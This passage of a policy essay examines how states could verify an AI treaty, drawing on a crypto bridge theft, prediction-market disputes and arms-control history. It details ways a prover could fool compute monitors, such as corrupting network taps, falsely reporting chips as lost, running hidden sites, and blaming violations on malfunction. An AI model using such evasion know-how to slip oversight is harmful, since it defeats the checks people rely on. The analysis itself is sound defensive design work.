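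LayerZero's report goes through five layers of protection and how each one performed. All five have a rough counterpart in an AI agreement:

| Layer | Result on April 18 | Counterpart in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verifiers that must sign | Failed, because there was only one | Number of states whose machines must agree |
| Wait for the transaction to settle | Worked, but on an invented transaction | Delay before the verifier accepts a record |
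| Protection of the signing keys | Worked | Protection of keys in taps and chips |
| Data reaching the verifier | Failed | Cables, sensors, registries and declarations |
| Test of the signature | Worked | Software that tests signatures and commitments |

The genuine signature covered a false statement. No improvement to the third or fifth layer would have prevented the theft. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits blockchain software, points out that a normal audit would also have missed the problem, because auditors examine a program's code rather than its settings or the outside servers it relies on. A treaty's experts could make the same mistake by certifying the design of a network tap without asking how it was installed.

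Anyone who compared the two ledgers could easily have spotted the false report. BlockSec found that Ethereum's ledger showed the bridge accepting message number 308 from Unichain, while Unichain's ledger showed that it had sent only 307. The bridge released the tokens without comparing the ledgers.

The damage then spread to systems that relied on the bridge. The attackers deposited most of the stolen rsETH with Aave, a lending service whose price oracle still valued it as fully backed. They borrowed ordinary ether against it and left the debt unpaid. To limit the losses, Aave froze ether lending on five blockchains, including three where the attackers had done nothing. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* gives estimates of $124 million to $230 million for Aave's possible losses. Similarly, if several states accepted another state's inspection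 results in place of their own, one false certificate could mislead all of them into decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Who chose to rely on one verifier?

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed KelpDAO for using a single verifier against LayerZero's advice. LayerZero said its own protocol had "functioned exactly as intended".

KelpDAO replied that LayerZero had shipped this setup as its default and approved it in private messages, yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. KelpDAO also cited public data on LayerZero's 2,665 active applications, of which about 47% required one verifier, 45% two, and about 5% three or more. It claimed that the subject had come up in eight meetings over about two and a half years, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed*.

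On May 8 LayerZero (2026) apologized, admitting that it should not have served as the only verifier for high-value transactions and that "we didn't police what our DVN was securing". Ten days later, it reported in its incident report that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers but had then reduced the number to one. According to The Defiant's article on the report, KelpDAO responded by repeating that LayerZero had approved the setup.

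These accounts are mostly compatible. KelpDAO controlled the setting, and LayerZero kept signing under it despite having advised that it was unsafe. Nearly half of all applications were in the same position, so it is hard to treat KelpDAO as an exception. But if KelpDAO did switch from two verifiers to one, the default explains less than KelpDAO suggests.

The switch matters for treaties whoever was to blame. OpenZeppelin describes the single verifier as a decision that KelpDAO made once and never reconsidered. If LayerZero's later report is right, someone did reconsider it and weakened the system. States could likewise agree on a strong inspection system and later loosen it through little-noticed technical adjustments, such as accepting readings from one sensor while another is under repair. Changing the number of required checks can matter as much as changing the limits themselves, so it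 should need the same signatures. LayerZero now recommends that applications have several people approve any change to their verifier settings.

LayerZero made or promised several other changes:

- Its verifier refuses to sign for any application that requires no other verifier.
- The verifier needs matching answers from several independent sources, with different providers, hosting arrangements and locations.
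- The company is writing a second version of the verifier's software, so that two separate programs will have to agree.
- New default settings require five verifiers where five are available, and at least three elsewhere.

The underlying protocol has not changed, so an application could still rely on one verifier that somebody else runs. KelpDAO moved its bridge to Chainlink, a competitor that requires at least 16 independent operators, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. That is a large improvement on one verifier, but how independent the operators are also depends on where they get their data. Sixteen operators who all consulted the same two servers would have made the same mistake as LayerZero's verifier.

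### Attackers who work for a state

Mandiant and CrowdStrike, two security companies that LayerZero hired, attribute the KelpDAO theft to North Korea with high confidence. With medium confidence, they attribute it to a group that also stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. According to LayerZero's report, the group works for North Korea's military intelligence service, mainly to raise money.

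Clapp's *DeFi's security crisis* (May 2026) cited an estimate by the research company TRM Labs that North Korean hackers were responsible for about 76% of the year's losses up to then. Almost all of this came from two thefts, at KelpDAO and at the exchange Drift. The percentage is now badly out of date, because the same two thefts make up less than 7% of the total through October. But they still show that patient operatives working for a state can deceive both the people who sign, as at Drift, and a machine that signs, as at KelpDAO.

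A state that wanted to break an AI agreement would have better access than these attackers did. North Korea's operatives had to break into the servers that supplied LayerZero's facts, whereas the state, as the prover, would already own the building, the power supply and the chips, and employ the people who fill in the declarations.

A government hiding a training run would also have to deceive the verifier for much longer. The attack on KelpDAO lasted about 80 minutes, by OpenZeppelin's account, and the thieves didn't mind that everyone knew about it the same day. The government's false evidence would need to hold up for months while the run continued, and probably for years afterwards. Cankaya notes that covert attackers fail if they slip up even once, but also that a state can build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it in secret. The verifier therefore can't count on seeing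 clumsy early attempts.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A signature on a piece of evidence establishes who or what produced it. Whether the evidence describes the world correctly depends on the conditions in which someone collected it, and those differ between the four main kinds:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Where false facts could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | What data crossed one cable | Data that travels by some other route |
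| Physical sensor | Conditions at the spot where it stands | Conditions that the prover has arranged |
| Chip registry | What makers, sellers and owners reported | False reports, and chips that nobody entered |
| Declaration of sites | Which sites a state admits to having | Sites missing from the list |

Taps are the strongest of the four because they collect data directly, and the prover can't choose afterwards what they collected. Declarations are the weakest, but they are still useful because a state that has signed a specific false declaration can't later explain a hidden site as a misunderstanding. The prover's manifest, which lists the work behind each slice of traffic, is also a declaration, but the verifier can test each entry against the recorded traffic.

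Cross-checking different kinds of evidence is like comparing message numbers 308 and 307 in the KelpDAO case. A power sensor might show that a building used far more electricity than its declared work required, or a registry might list more chips in the building than the declaration did. Such comparisons work best if they happen automatically and before anyone relies on the evidence. The mismatch at KelpDAO was plainly visible, but too late to help.

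### What Cankaya's design answers

Cankaya's design would defeat the trick that worked on LayerZero, in which altered servers gave the verifier one answer and the monitoring tools another. The optical splitters give every machine in the audit room the same input, and the commitments fix each record before the prover knows which ones the verifier will pick.

Recomputation is the bigger improvement. LayerZero's verifier relied on a server's report that a transfer had happened, whereas a false description of AI work should produce a mismatch when the machines repeat the work. All sides' machines must agree before any result leaves the room, which is like requiring several verifiers on a bridge. This version is stronger because the verifiers belong to rivals and use hardware from different sources.

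The verifier would also notice if commitments stopped arriving, so a prover who attacked the taps would have to make them produce believable commitments, not just disable them. Somebody could still remove commitments between the taps and the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the taps could regularly sign a summary of everything they have sent, so that the verifier would notice any gap.

But agreement in the audit room proves only that the prover supplied a true record of what crossed the cable. The servers could still have communicated by another route. Cankaya explicitly assumes that the prover can communicate with a monitored group of servers only through the tapped link. Guards, enclosures and inspections have to make that assumption true. All the cryptography depends on them, just as LayerZero's verifier depended on its servers.

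Two additions would narrow this gap. One is resource accounting, which compares the work in the records with the work the chips could have done in the same time. If the recorded work would keep the chips busy for 70% of a month, hidden work can't have taken more than the other 30%. The verifier can then focus on checking whether the chips were idle during that time. When Cankaya's draft appeared in June 2026, other researchers were working on this method but had not published their results.

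The other addition is a memory challenge. The verifier fills a machine's entire memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. A machine that answers correctly and quickly has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a whole group of servers this way would take tens of minutes, and clearing the disks would take hours. One unsolved problem is that a machine might fetch the answers from its neighbor. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

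### Data centers that nobody declared

A bridge can safely ignore a source it doesn't know about. LayerZero's system accepts messages only from a counterpart that the application's owner has registered, so an unregistered source can't release any tokens. A treaty verifier can't ignore unknown data centers, because a hidden one can do harm without sending any messages. So besides confirming what happened at known sites, as a bridge does, the verifier has to establish that nothing prohibited happened at unknown ones.

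No part of Cankaya's design applies to a building without taps. Random sampling can't help either. If all the forbidden work takes place at an undeclared site, the existing records cover none of it, so the verifier has no chance of catching a violation however many records it checks.

More checking could even make hidden chips less likely to be found. Suppose a state keeps 10% of its chips at a secret site, declares the other 90%, and follows every rule with those. Every audit would find no violations. After a few years the verifier might have excellent evidence about the declared chips and might cut spending on the intelligence work that could find the rest. Governments should therefore report audit results as covering "declared facilities", and never as showing that a country complies.

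The methods that can find hidden sites are the older ones: intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and a count of how many chips exist. The count is closest in spirit to a bridge, because it rests on a similar equation:

chips made or imported = chips in declared use + chips destroyed or exported + chips missing

If inspectors in the factories know the left side accurately, a secret site must appear as an error somewhere on the right side. This constrains a cheating state, but the constraint is weakest for chips made before the count began and chips that arrive through countries outside the agreement.

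### Chips that a state reports missing

The last term in the equation is also a problem, because a state can make its accounts balance by reporting chips as lost.

Suppose a country has a million registered AI chips and moves 5,000 of them to a secret site, but still lists them as installed in declared data centers. Inspectors can easily catch this by picking 3,000 registered chips at random and asking to see them. With 0.5% of the chips absent, the chance that all 3,000 are in place is 0.995^3,000, or about 1 in 3 million. This assumes that inspectors arrive before anyone can move chips between buildings and can tell a working chip from a dummy.

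If the country instead reports that the 5,000 chips disappeared in transit, they come off the list inspectors choose from. Every chip still on the list is where it should be, so inspectors find nothing in the same 3,000 checks that would otherwise almost certainly have exposed the missing chips. This could matter because researchers who study verification worry about jobs that use thousands of chips for months, and a reported loss of half a percent of a large stock doesn't sound suspicious.

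One remedy is to count missing chips as if they were still running. Under a cap of one million chips, a state that reported 5,000 missing could operate only 995,000 until it found the rest or proved they were destroyed. A state that hid chips would gain no extra computing, while an honest state would give up a little capacity after real losses and so have a reason to guard its shipments. The rule works less well for agreements that limit what chips do rather than how many there are, because 5,000 unmonitored chips could run a forbidden model regardless of how the other 995,000 were used. Such an agreement needs to set a low limit on unexplained losses and let the other parties demand an investigation when a state exceeds it.

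### When a sensor goes dark

Every monitoring system sometimes loses a source of information, so its designers have to decide what happens when it does. The system can fail open, meaning activity continues without the missing check, or fail closed, meaning activity stops until the check works again.

LayerZero's verifier failed open, meaning that it continued with whatever sources remained when the outside provider's servers stopped responding. Continuing is usually sensible, because customers dislike delays and most outages are accidental, but an attacker can also cause an outage. Suppose a verifier has five sources and accepts any answer on which all the responding sources agree. An attacker who controls one source and blocks the other four can make it accept anything. If the verifier instead needs three matching answers and stops when it can't get them, the attacker has to control three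 sources to get a false answer accepted, but can halt the service by blocking any three.

Cankaya's audit room releases no result if the machines disagree. This protects the prover's secrets, but the prover's AI chips keep working while the two states argue, so the rule puts no pressure on a prover who would be happy with a long delay.

The taps would probably fail open too. A tap normally works on a copy of the traffic, so the data keeps flowing if the tap breaks. A gateway that all traffic has to pass through could fail closed by cutting the connection. That would stop results from leaving the building, but the chips inside could keep computing.

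Cankaya's sensors for radio signals and sound protect the prover's secrets by sending the verifier nothing except an alarm when they detect a violation. If a sensor loses power, the verifier can't tell, because a working sensor in a compliant data center also sends nothing. A short signal at fixed times would solve this while revealing only that the sensor is working.

If a treaty requires computing to stop whenever monitoring fails, accidental breakdowns will also cause shutdowns. Suppose a data center has 1,000 taps that fail independently, and each works 99.9% of the time. The chance that at least one is out of order at a given moment is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. A rule that stopped the whole site whenever any tap failed would therefore keep it closed most of the time. If the rule stopped only the servers behind the broken tap, the site would lose 0.1% of its capacity on average.

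| When a tap goes dark | Cost of honest breakdowns | Opportunity for abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps running | None | The prover can work unobserved for as long as the fault lasts |
| The servers behind that tap stop | About 0.1% of capacity | The tap's maker can stop those servers |
| The whole site stops | 63% of capacity | The tap's maker can shut down the site |

Stopping only the affected servers is the most reasonable of these rules, but the prover would still worry about who made the taps, because a verifier that could make its own taps fail could switch off a rival's computers during a crisis and claim the taps had malfunctioned.

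A second tap on each cable would reduce that danger. If the two taps failed independently, both would be down only one millionth of the time, so the servers would almost never have to stop. But a backup can recreate the conditions of the KelpDAO theft, because a prover that had secretly corrupted one tap would only have to disable the other to make the verifier rely on the corrupted one. The servers should be allowed to run on a single tap for a few hours at most, and the verifier should recheck an unusually large share of the records from that period.

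The states would also need a way to tell accidental faults from cheating. Cankaya warns that a technical fault doesn't show what caused it. If the verifier excuses every fault, states can easily pass off cheating as malfunction, but if it treats every fault as cheating, the agreement soon collapses. Cankaya proposes an agreed budget for faults in the audit room, and taps could have one too. A tap that is 99.9% reliable should be down for about nine hours a year. A verifier could accept nine hours spread over a year without asking about motives, but a hundred taps failing on the same night would need an explanation, even if each was still within its budget.

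## Who decides whether a rule was broken?

When a hundred taps fail on one night and the prover blames a power surge, somebody has to judge whether to accept the explanation. Blockchain designers have had more trouble automating this judgment than automating recording or checking. Slashing avoids the difficulty because the protocol defines two contradictory votes as a violation. But most rules are written in ordinary words, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the words apply.

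The betting site Polymarket has produced many disputes of this kind. Its customers bet on real events, and if a rule is unclear, one side loses money.

### How Polymarket settles a bet

Customers buy "Yes" or "No" shares in a question, such as whether two governments will agree on something by a certain date. Winning shares pay one dollar and losing shares pay nothing. To find out who won, Polymarket relies on UMA, an "optimistic" oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket's documentation describes the steps:

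1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can object within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. After an objection, someone proposes an answer again. A second objection sends the question to the holders of UMA's token.
4. The holders debate for a day or two and then vote for about two days, with more votes for those who have staked more tokens.

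People object to only about 1.5% of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), but a lot of money can depend on these objections. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputed questions up to October 2025, on which people had traded about $972 million.

UMA rewards voters who agree with the final result and takes part of the stake of those who don't. Suppose a voter gains *a* for agreeing and loses *b* for disagreeing, and thinks Yes will win with probability *r*. A Yes vote is worth *ra* − (1 − *r*)*b* on average, and a No vote is worth (1 − *r*)*a* − *rb*. The difference is (2*r* − 1)(*a* + *b*), so a voter who cares only about these payments should vote Yes whenever *r* is above one half, whatever really happened.

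*Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) compares this to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that other judges will pick. The vote usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to converge on. If the truth is unclear, voters may converge on the known opinion of a large holder. In October 2025 the five largest holders had 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest had over 65%, enough to pass a result by themselves.

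### The minerals deal

In early 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to give President Trump rare earth metals before April. Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April* reproduces the rules. Any deal between the United States and Ukraine by March 31 would count if it explicitly involved Ukrainian rare earths. An announcement was enough, even if the deal never took effect. The evidence had to be official information from the two governments.

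Both sides had some evidence. The governments had settled a text in February, but they called off the signing after Trump and President Zelenskyy argued in front of reporters. In March Trump said that a signing was near, which could be read as announcing a deal or predicting one. UMA's voters decided in late March that the answer was Yes. The two governments signed on April 30, a month after the deadline.

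People who had bet on No accused a large holder of taking over the vote. A widely shared claim at the time was that one person had cast five million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of the total. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* identified an account with over 1.3 million tokens, but also reported that nobody seemed to have made much money. Even a quarter of the votes would not have decided the outcome, because the threshold was 65% and other holders would have had to supply 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points. We can't tell from the votes whether those holders honestly read the rules the same way, followed a large holder to avoid the penalty, or had bets of their own.

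Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules. It still refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure. After the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero similarly said that its protocol had worked as intended. In both cases the procedure ran correctly and produced an answer that the company running the service did not defend.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, defended the voters in a later dispute, telling DL News that token holders want the price of their tokens to rise and that a manipulated system would make the tokens worthless. That is a good reason to expect that voters won't loot openly, but a weaker reason to trust every individual verdict, because UMA kept Polymarket's business after the minerals vote, and a holder with a large enough bet could gain more from winning it than from protecting the token price.

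### A filter on proposals

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a proposal in *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) to let Polymarket limit who may propose an answer. Proposers now need a record of at least five proposals in six months with 95% accuracy. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with the month before. Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, can also change the new contract's code if both sign.

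That is a large improvement, although a comparison of two months can't rule out other causes. But the reform mainly keeps out careless proposers. Anyone can still object to an answer, and the same token holders still decide, so questions with unclear wording are handled as before. Polymarket can publish additional context after trading has begun, and voters are supposed to consider it, but they still make the decision.

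Two disputes in June 2026 tested the new arrangement. One was over whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any before May 31. The voters chose No. Objectors argued that Strategy had sold some in time but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing after the deadline. *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (Haberler, 2026) reports that two investors then sued Polymarket, citing Strategy's statement that it had sold 32 bitcoins.

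The other question was whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. The two governments announced a memorandum just before the deadline. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* explains that it promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but gave the parties 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. On June 17, more than 99% of the voting power was behind Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Trump said the same day that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them", but Yes still won. One losing bettor calculated that seven holders, all of whom had voted Yes, had 50.3% of the voting power. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) gives a similar figure of nine holders with half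 the votes.

The 99% majority is weak evidence of who was right, because once Yes looked likely to win, every voter had a financial reason to vote Yes, whichever reading was better.

Voters chose No on Strategy's sale because the proof came after the deadline, even though the sale itself came before it. They chose Yes on the Iran memorandum, which also came before the deadline, even though its formal signing came later. Both verdicts are defensible because the two questions had different rules. An AI agreement would face the same timing problem, because audits may examine records that are months or years old. Its drafters should decide in advance whether a violation dates from the act or from its discovery.

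Better evidence would not have prevented most of these arguments. In 2025 people traded over $200 million on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit, and photographs showed what he wore, but traders still disagreed about whether it was a suit. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) recounts that after the rapper Cardi B danced on stage at the 2026 Super Bowl, Polymarket decided that this counted as a performance, while its competitor Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds. States would also need the option of declining to decide, because some findings will be inconclusive, and a procedure that allows only "guilty" and "innocent" will force a guess.

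### Faults that look like cheating

Disputes over wording would arise under the more ambitious AI rules. Suppose a treaty forbids using AI for covert influence campaigns. The machines in the audit room might all show that an approved model wrote a text, and the two governments could still disagree about whether it was propaganda or advertising.

An AI agreement would also need a way to tell cheating from error, a problem that Polymarket mostly avoids. When recomputation gives a different result from the record, the prover may have secretly run another model, but a cosmic ray may also have changed a bit in a chip, or the screening software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. As with the failed taps, a cheat can blame a malfunction. Cankaya cites the overconfident American assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating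 over ambiguous technical evidence.

Scale makes this worse. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it makes five million checks a day and one in a million gives a false mismatch, it will raise five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If cheating by the prover causes one real mismatch during that year, only about one alarm in 1,800 is real.

The simplest remedy is to run the check again. If each check had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a false mismatch, two in a row would occur about once in 550 years. But many faults would repeat. If the prover's chip made an error during the original work, the record is wrong, and every correct recomputation will disagree with it. A software bug will also give the same wrong verdict each time. Repetition resolves mismatches caused by faults in the auditors' machines, but not those caused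 by a fault in the prover's machine, and a prover who cheated would claim to have had such a fault.

Checking neighboring records helps distinguish an isolated fault from a violation. Suppose the verifier checks 1,000 more records from the same servers. If the first mismatch was an isolated fault, there is only about a 0.1% chance of finding another. If the prover was running a forbidden model in 1% of the records, the chance of finding no others is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A defective chip could also cause a cluster of mismatches, but they would all come from that chip, which inspectors could then test. The method doesn't help with a violation confined to a single record, because it looks the same as an isolated error caused by a cosmic ray.

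Cankaya wants the prover and verifier to agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation, which should end in a finding of either technical error or malice. In the draft, Cankaya leaves the details open and asks what nuclear, chemical and biological verification might teach. The following version shows how such a procedure could work. The percentages are invented, and the states would have to replace them with rates measured in a trial period.

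| Stage | What the prover discloses | False alarms that remain unexplained | Number left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mismatch | Only that a check failed | All | 1,825 |
| Repeat on other machines | Nothing more | 10% | 183 |
| Neighboring records and error logs | Whether the other records pass, and which chips have known faults | 5% of those | 9 |
| Joint examination | Access to the hardware and its operators | 10% of those | 1 |

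If no stage dismisses the one real violation, it accounts for about 1 in 1,800 alarms at the start, 1 in 10 of those remaining after the third stage, and roughly 1 in 2 after the last. The most intrusive step happens about ten times a year instead of five times a day, so an honest prover reveals few secrets.

An agreed budget for faults, like the one for taps, would help here too. If nine unexplained cases a year are normal, a year with twenty or more would happen by chance less than once in 500 years.

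Both sides could abuse the procedure. A verifier that wanted the prover's secrets could keep claiming to be unsatisfied until it reached the joint examination, so the treaty should specify which tests an alarm must fail before it moves up a stage. A prover could stall by refusing access at the last stage. Cankaya's procedure can't guarantee a finding if one party stops cooperating, and the treaty would have to define in advance what a refusal means.

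### How arms control handles ambiguous findings

Arms-control treaties have generally used one of three methods to decide whether a party broke the rules. The simplest is a consultative commission, in which the parties discuss suspicions in private. The United States and the Soviet Union created one under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It could consider doubts about compliance, but it had no neutral party to settle them and took no votes.

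The commission's best-known case concerned a huge radar that everyone could see. American satellites found it in 1983, under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one was far inland. The Soviet government answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans pointed out that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars. The Soviets in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its radars in Greenland and Britain.

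Years of meetings did not settle the question, even after the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987. In October 1989, after the government had agreed to dismantle the radar, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally admitted to his country's legislature that it violated the treaty. The two sides had argued for six years about the radar's purpose, though its location and shape were never in doubt, and the argument ended because Soviet politics had changed. AI chips would cause the same problem, because a data center built for permitted work can look just like one built for a forbidden training run.

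The second method is a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That takes 31 votes, so the accused state would need very broad support. By contrast, under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection can begin only if 30 of 51 council members approve it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is much better for catching a cheating state with powerful allies. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a public accusation could damage relations and the inspectors might find nothing.

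The third is a vote by an executive body. By late 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had documented years of undeclared nuclear work in Iran. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. Britain, France and Germany had been negotiating with Iran in the meantime and didn't want a formal finding to interrupt the talks.

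| Method | Who decides | If the parties can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| UMA vote | Token holders, in proportion to their stakes | The larger holders win |
| Consultative commission | The two states, jointly | Nothing happens, and each keeps its own opinion |
| Challenge inspection | Any one member can start it | The inspection goes ahead |
| Executive vote | A council of member states | The majority decides, when it is ready to |

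UMA's vote looks most like the last method and shares its main weakness, that voters may have interests in the outcome. The Board's members at least vote openly as governments, and their citizens and allies can hold them responsible. UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, and CTech reports that some accounts that voted on the Iran question also seemed to hold bets on it.

A vote can't replace the judgment of two rival powers, since neither would accept being outvoted on national security. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance, which leaves each state to reach its own verdict. A commission is therefore the natural place for the two to argue. They should combine it with an inspection that goes ahead by default, so that neither can block the collection of evidence by prolonging the talks. A wider council would still help persuade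 other countries, which have to decide which of the two to believe.

### What a program can judge

Machines can do most of the recording and checking, as long as people guard the equipment. They can also decide whether a rule was broken when that takes only a comparison. Polymarket needs no vote to settle bets on whether bitcoin's price will rise within an hour, because the inputs and the comparison are fixed in advance. In the same way, a program can check a training run's total computation against a limit, or a model's fingerprint against a list of approved models. Negotiators can reduce later disputes by writing rules of this kind, but they still have to choose the number, and a state can obey a numerical limit while defeating its purpose.

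AI models could answer some of the harder questions. Wen and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket questions and had them search the web for evidence. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the final result in 232 cases, or 89.6%. Newer models would probably do better. But the study measured only agreement with UMA's results, so a model with a perfect score would have repeated any mistakes the voters made.

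The same models were poor at predicting from the rules alone which questions would lead to disputes. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that most disputes come from unexpected events and conflicting reports, not from badly written rules. If this holds for treaties, careful drafting will prevent fewer disputes than negotiators hope, and they should put more effort into the procedure for handling disputes.

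Two states would also have to agree on which model to use as a judge, and whoever trained it would become a trusted party. Secret tests raise a related problem. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a verifier may need to hide its tests, since a prover who knew them could prepare computations that pass while defeating the tests' purpose. That is a good reason to use secret tests to decide where to investigate, but a finding of violation that rested on one would be much harder to justify, because the accused state could not examine the evidence against it.

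Programs should be able to close an alarm but not to declare a violation. If a program wrongly dismisses a mismatch as a hardware fault, the verifier can reopen the case from the stored records. But a government that has publicly accused a rival of cheating can't easily withdraw the accusation. People should decide whether to declare a violation, and they will consider things no audit measures, such as whether an accusation would end negotiations on another issue.

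## Would penalties deter a state?

A finding of violation deters a state only if the state expects to lose something as a result. For Ethereum validators, slashing makes the loss automatic because Ethereum already holds their deposits.

### What Ethereum punishes

Slashing applies only to validators that contradict themselves, as eth2book's *Slashing* explains, for example by signing two different blocks for the same place in the record. The protocol expels the validator, takes a small penalty, and holds the rest of the deposit for about 36 days. Halfway through that period it takes a second penalty, which depends on how many other validators contradicted themselves at around the same time:

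second penalty = *B* × 3*S*/*T*, up to a maximum of *B*

Here *B* is the validator's deposit, *S* is the total deposits of offenders in the 18 days before and after, and *T* is all deposits on the network. If the offenders hold 1% of all deposits, each loses 3% of its own. If they hold a third, the minimum needed to finalize two contradictory histories, each loses everything. Signatures don't show why a validator contradicted itself, so the formula uses scale as a stand-in for intent.

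A validator that breaks the rules alone loses very little. Rated's *Slashings*, a count from about June 2026, lists the penalty as 0.1 ether, or 0.3% of a 32-ether deposit, which is less than the 1% in Ethereum's own documentation. Rated counts 573 validators slashed since the system started in December 2020, including 77 in the largest incident. By February 2024, 414 of the about 1.17 million validators that had ever made a deposit had been slashed, or 1 in 2,800, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* (2024).

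Almost all of these cases were accidents. According to eth2book, all but one appear to have come from an operator running the same validator on two machines, perhaps to have a backup. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes a typical example from September 2025, which cost 39 validators part of their deposits. Their operator, Ankr, had mistakenly started second copies of them during maintenance. SSV Network supplied the software for the original copies and had an interest in blaming someone else, but Ankr confirmed the mistake. Professionals have not done obviously better than amateurs. Of Rated's 573 cases, 243 involved operators with more than 5,000 validators and 227 involved people running their own.

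The exception came in April 2023, when a validator used a weakness in relay software to take about $25 million from automated traders. According to a comment quoted by Unchained (2023), its penalty was about $1,800, so the gain was some 14,000 times the fine. Blockworks' *Ethereum Validator Goes Rogue, Frontruns MEV Bots for $25M* (2023) reported that Flashbots, which develops the software, fixed the weakness. The only serious threat of punishment came from the courts a year later, when American prosecutors charged two brothers over the affair. CoinGeek reported that they faced up to 20 years in prison if convicted on all counts.

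This record gives little evidence about whether slashing deters the attacks it was designed for. Nobody has attempted one on Ethereum, either because potential attackers feared the penalty or because they had too little to gain.

### The price of an attack

Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, has worked out how large the cost of an attack has to be. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, makes the argument in three steps:

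1. People join a blockchain's record-keeping until it stops being profitable. If they supply *N* units of computing power, each unit costs *c* to run for the time it takes to produce a block, and the reward for a block is *p*, then *Nc* = *p*.
2. An attacker needs more power than all the honest participants together. Using *A* times their power for *t* blocks costs *A* × *t* × *Nc*, which has to be more than *V*, the value of a successful attack.
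3. Replacing *Nc* with *p* gives the condition for security, *p* > *V*/(*A* × *t*).

The network has to pay *p* for every block indefinitely, while an attacker pays only once. In Budish's main example, the cheapest attack on Bitcoin uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, so *A* × *t* is about 20. The reward for each block therefore has to be at least 5% of what an attacker could steal. Protection against a $1 billion theft would cost $50 million every ten minutes, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Bitcoin's reward has averaged about $250,000 a block, which by the same formula protects only against thefts of up to $5 million.

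Budish suggests that Bitcoin has nevertheless survived because its specialized chips have no other use, so an attack that crashed the currency would also make the attacker's equipment worthless. The attacker would lose the value of the equipment and not just the cost of running it for two hours, which makes the system roughly 2,500 times more secure for the same money. But this defense doesn't work against someone who wants a crash, such as a speculator who has bet against the currency or a hostile government.

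Critics of the argument have mostly looked for a way to punish the attacker alone. Many told Budish that Bitcoin's users would abandon the attacker's version of the record. They probably would, but Budish points out that security would then depend on a group of people whom everyone has to trust. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) offers a technical answer, a protocol that is open to anyone and still guarantees economic security. An earlier draft, *Can open decentralized ledgers be economically secure?*, had concluded that block rewards, which Bitcoin uses, are ineffective for this purpose.

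Slashing is the other technical answer. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that a protocol can punish attackers without harming honest participants if the attackers hold less than two-thirds of all deposits and messages arrive within a known time. Bitcoin can't do this because someone who arrives after an attack sees two versions of the record and can't tell which group was honest, so any rule that punished the attackers could equally punish their victims.

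Slashing also misses validators who stop voting, because they leave no contradictory signatures and may have had a power cut. Budish calculates that an attacker could halt Ethereum for a day at a cost of 0.09% of the honest deposits, or for a week at 4.68%. A prover whose monitoring equipment stops reporting would be in a similar position to these validators.

### Penalties for states

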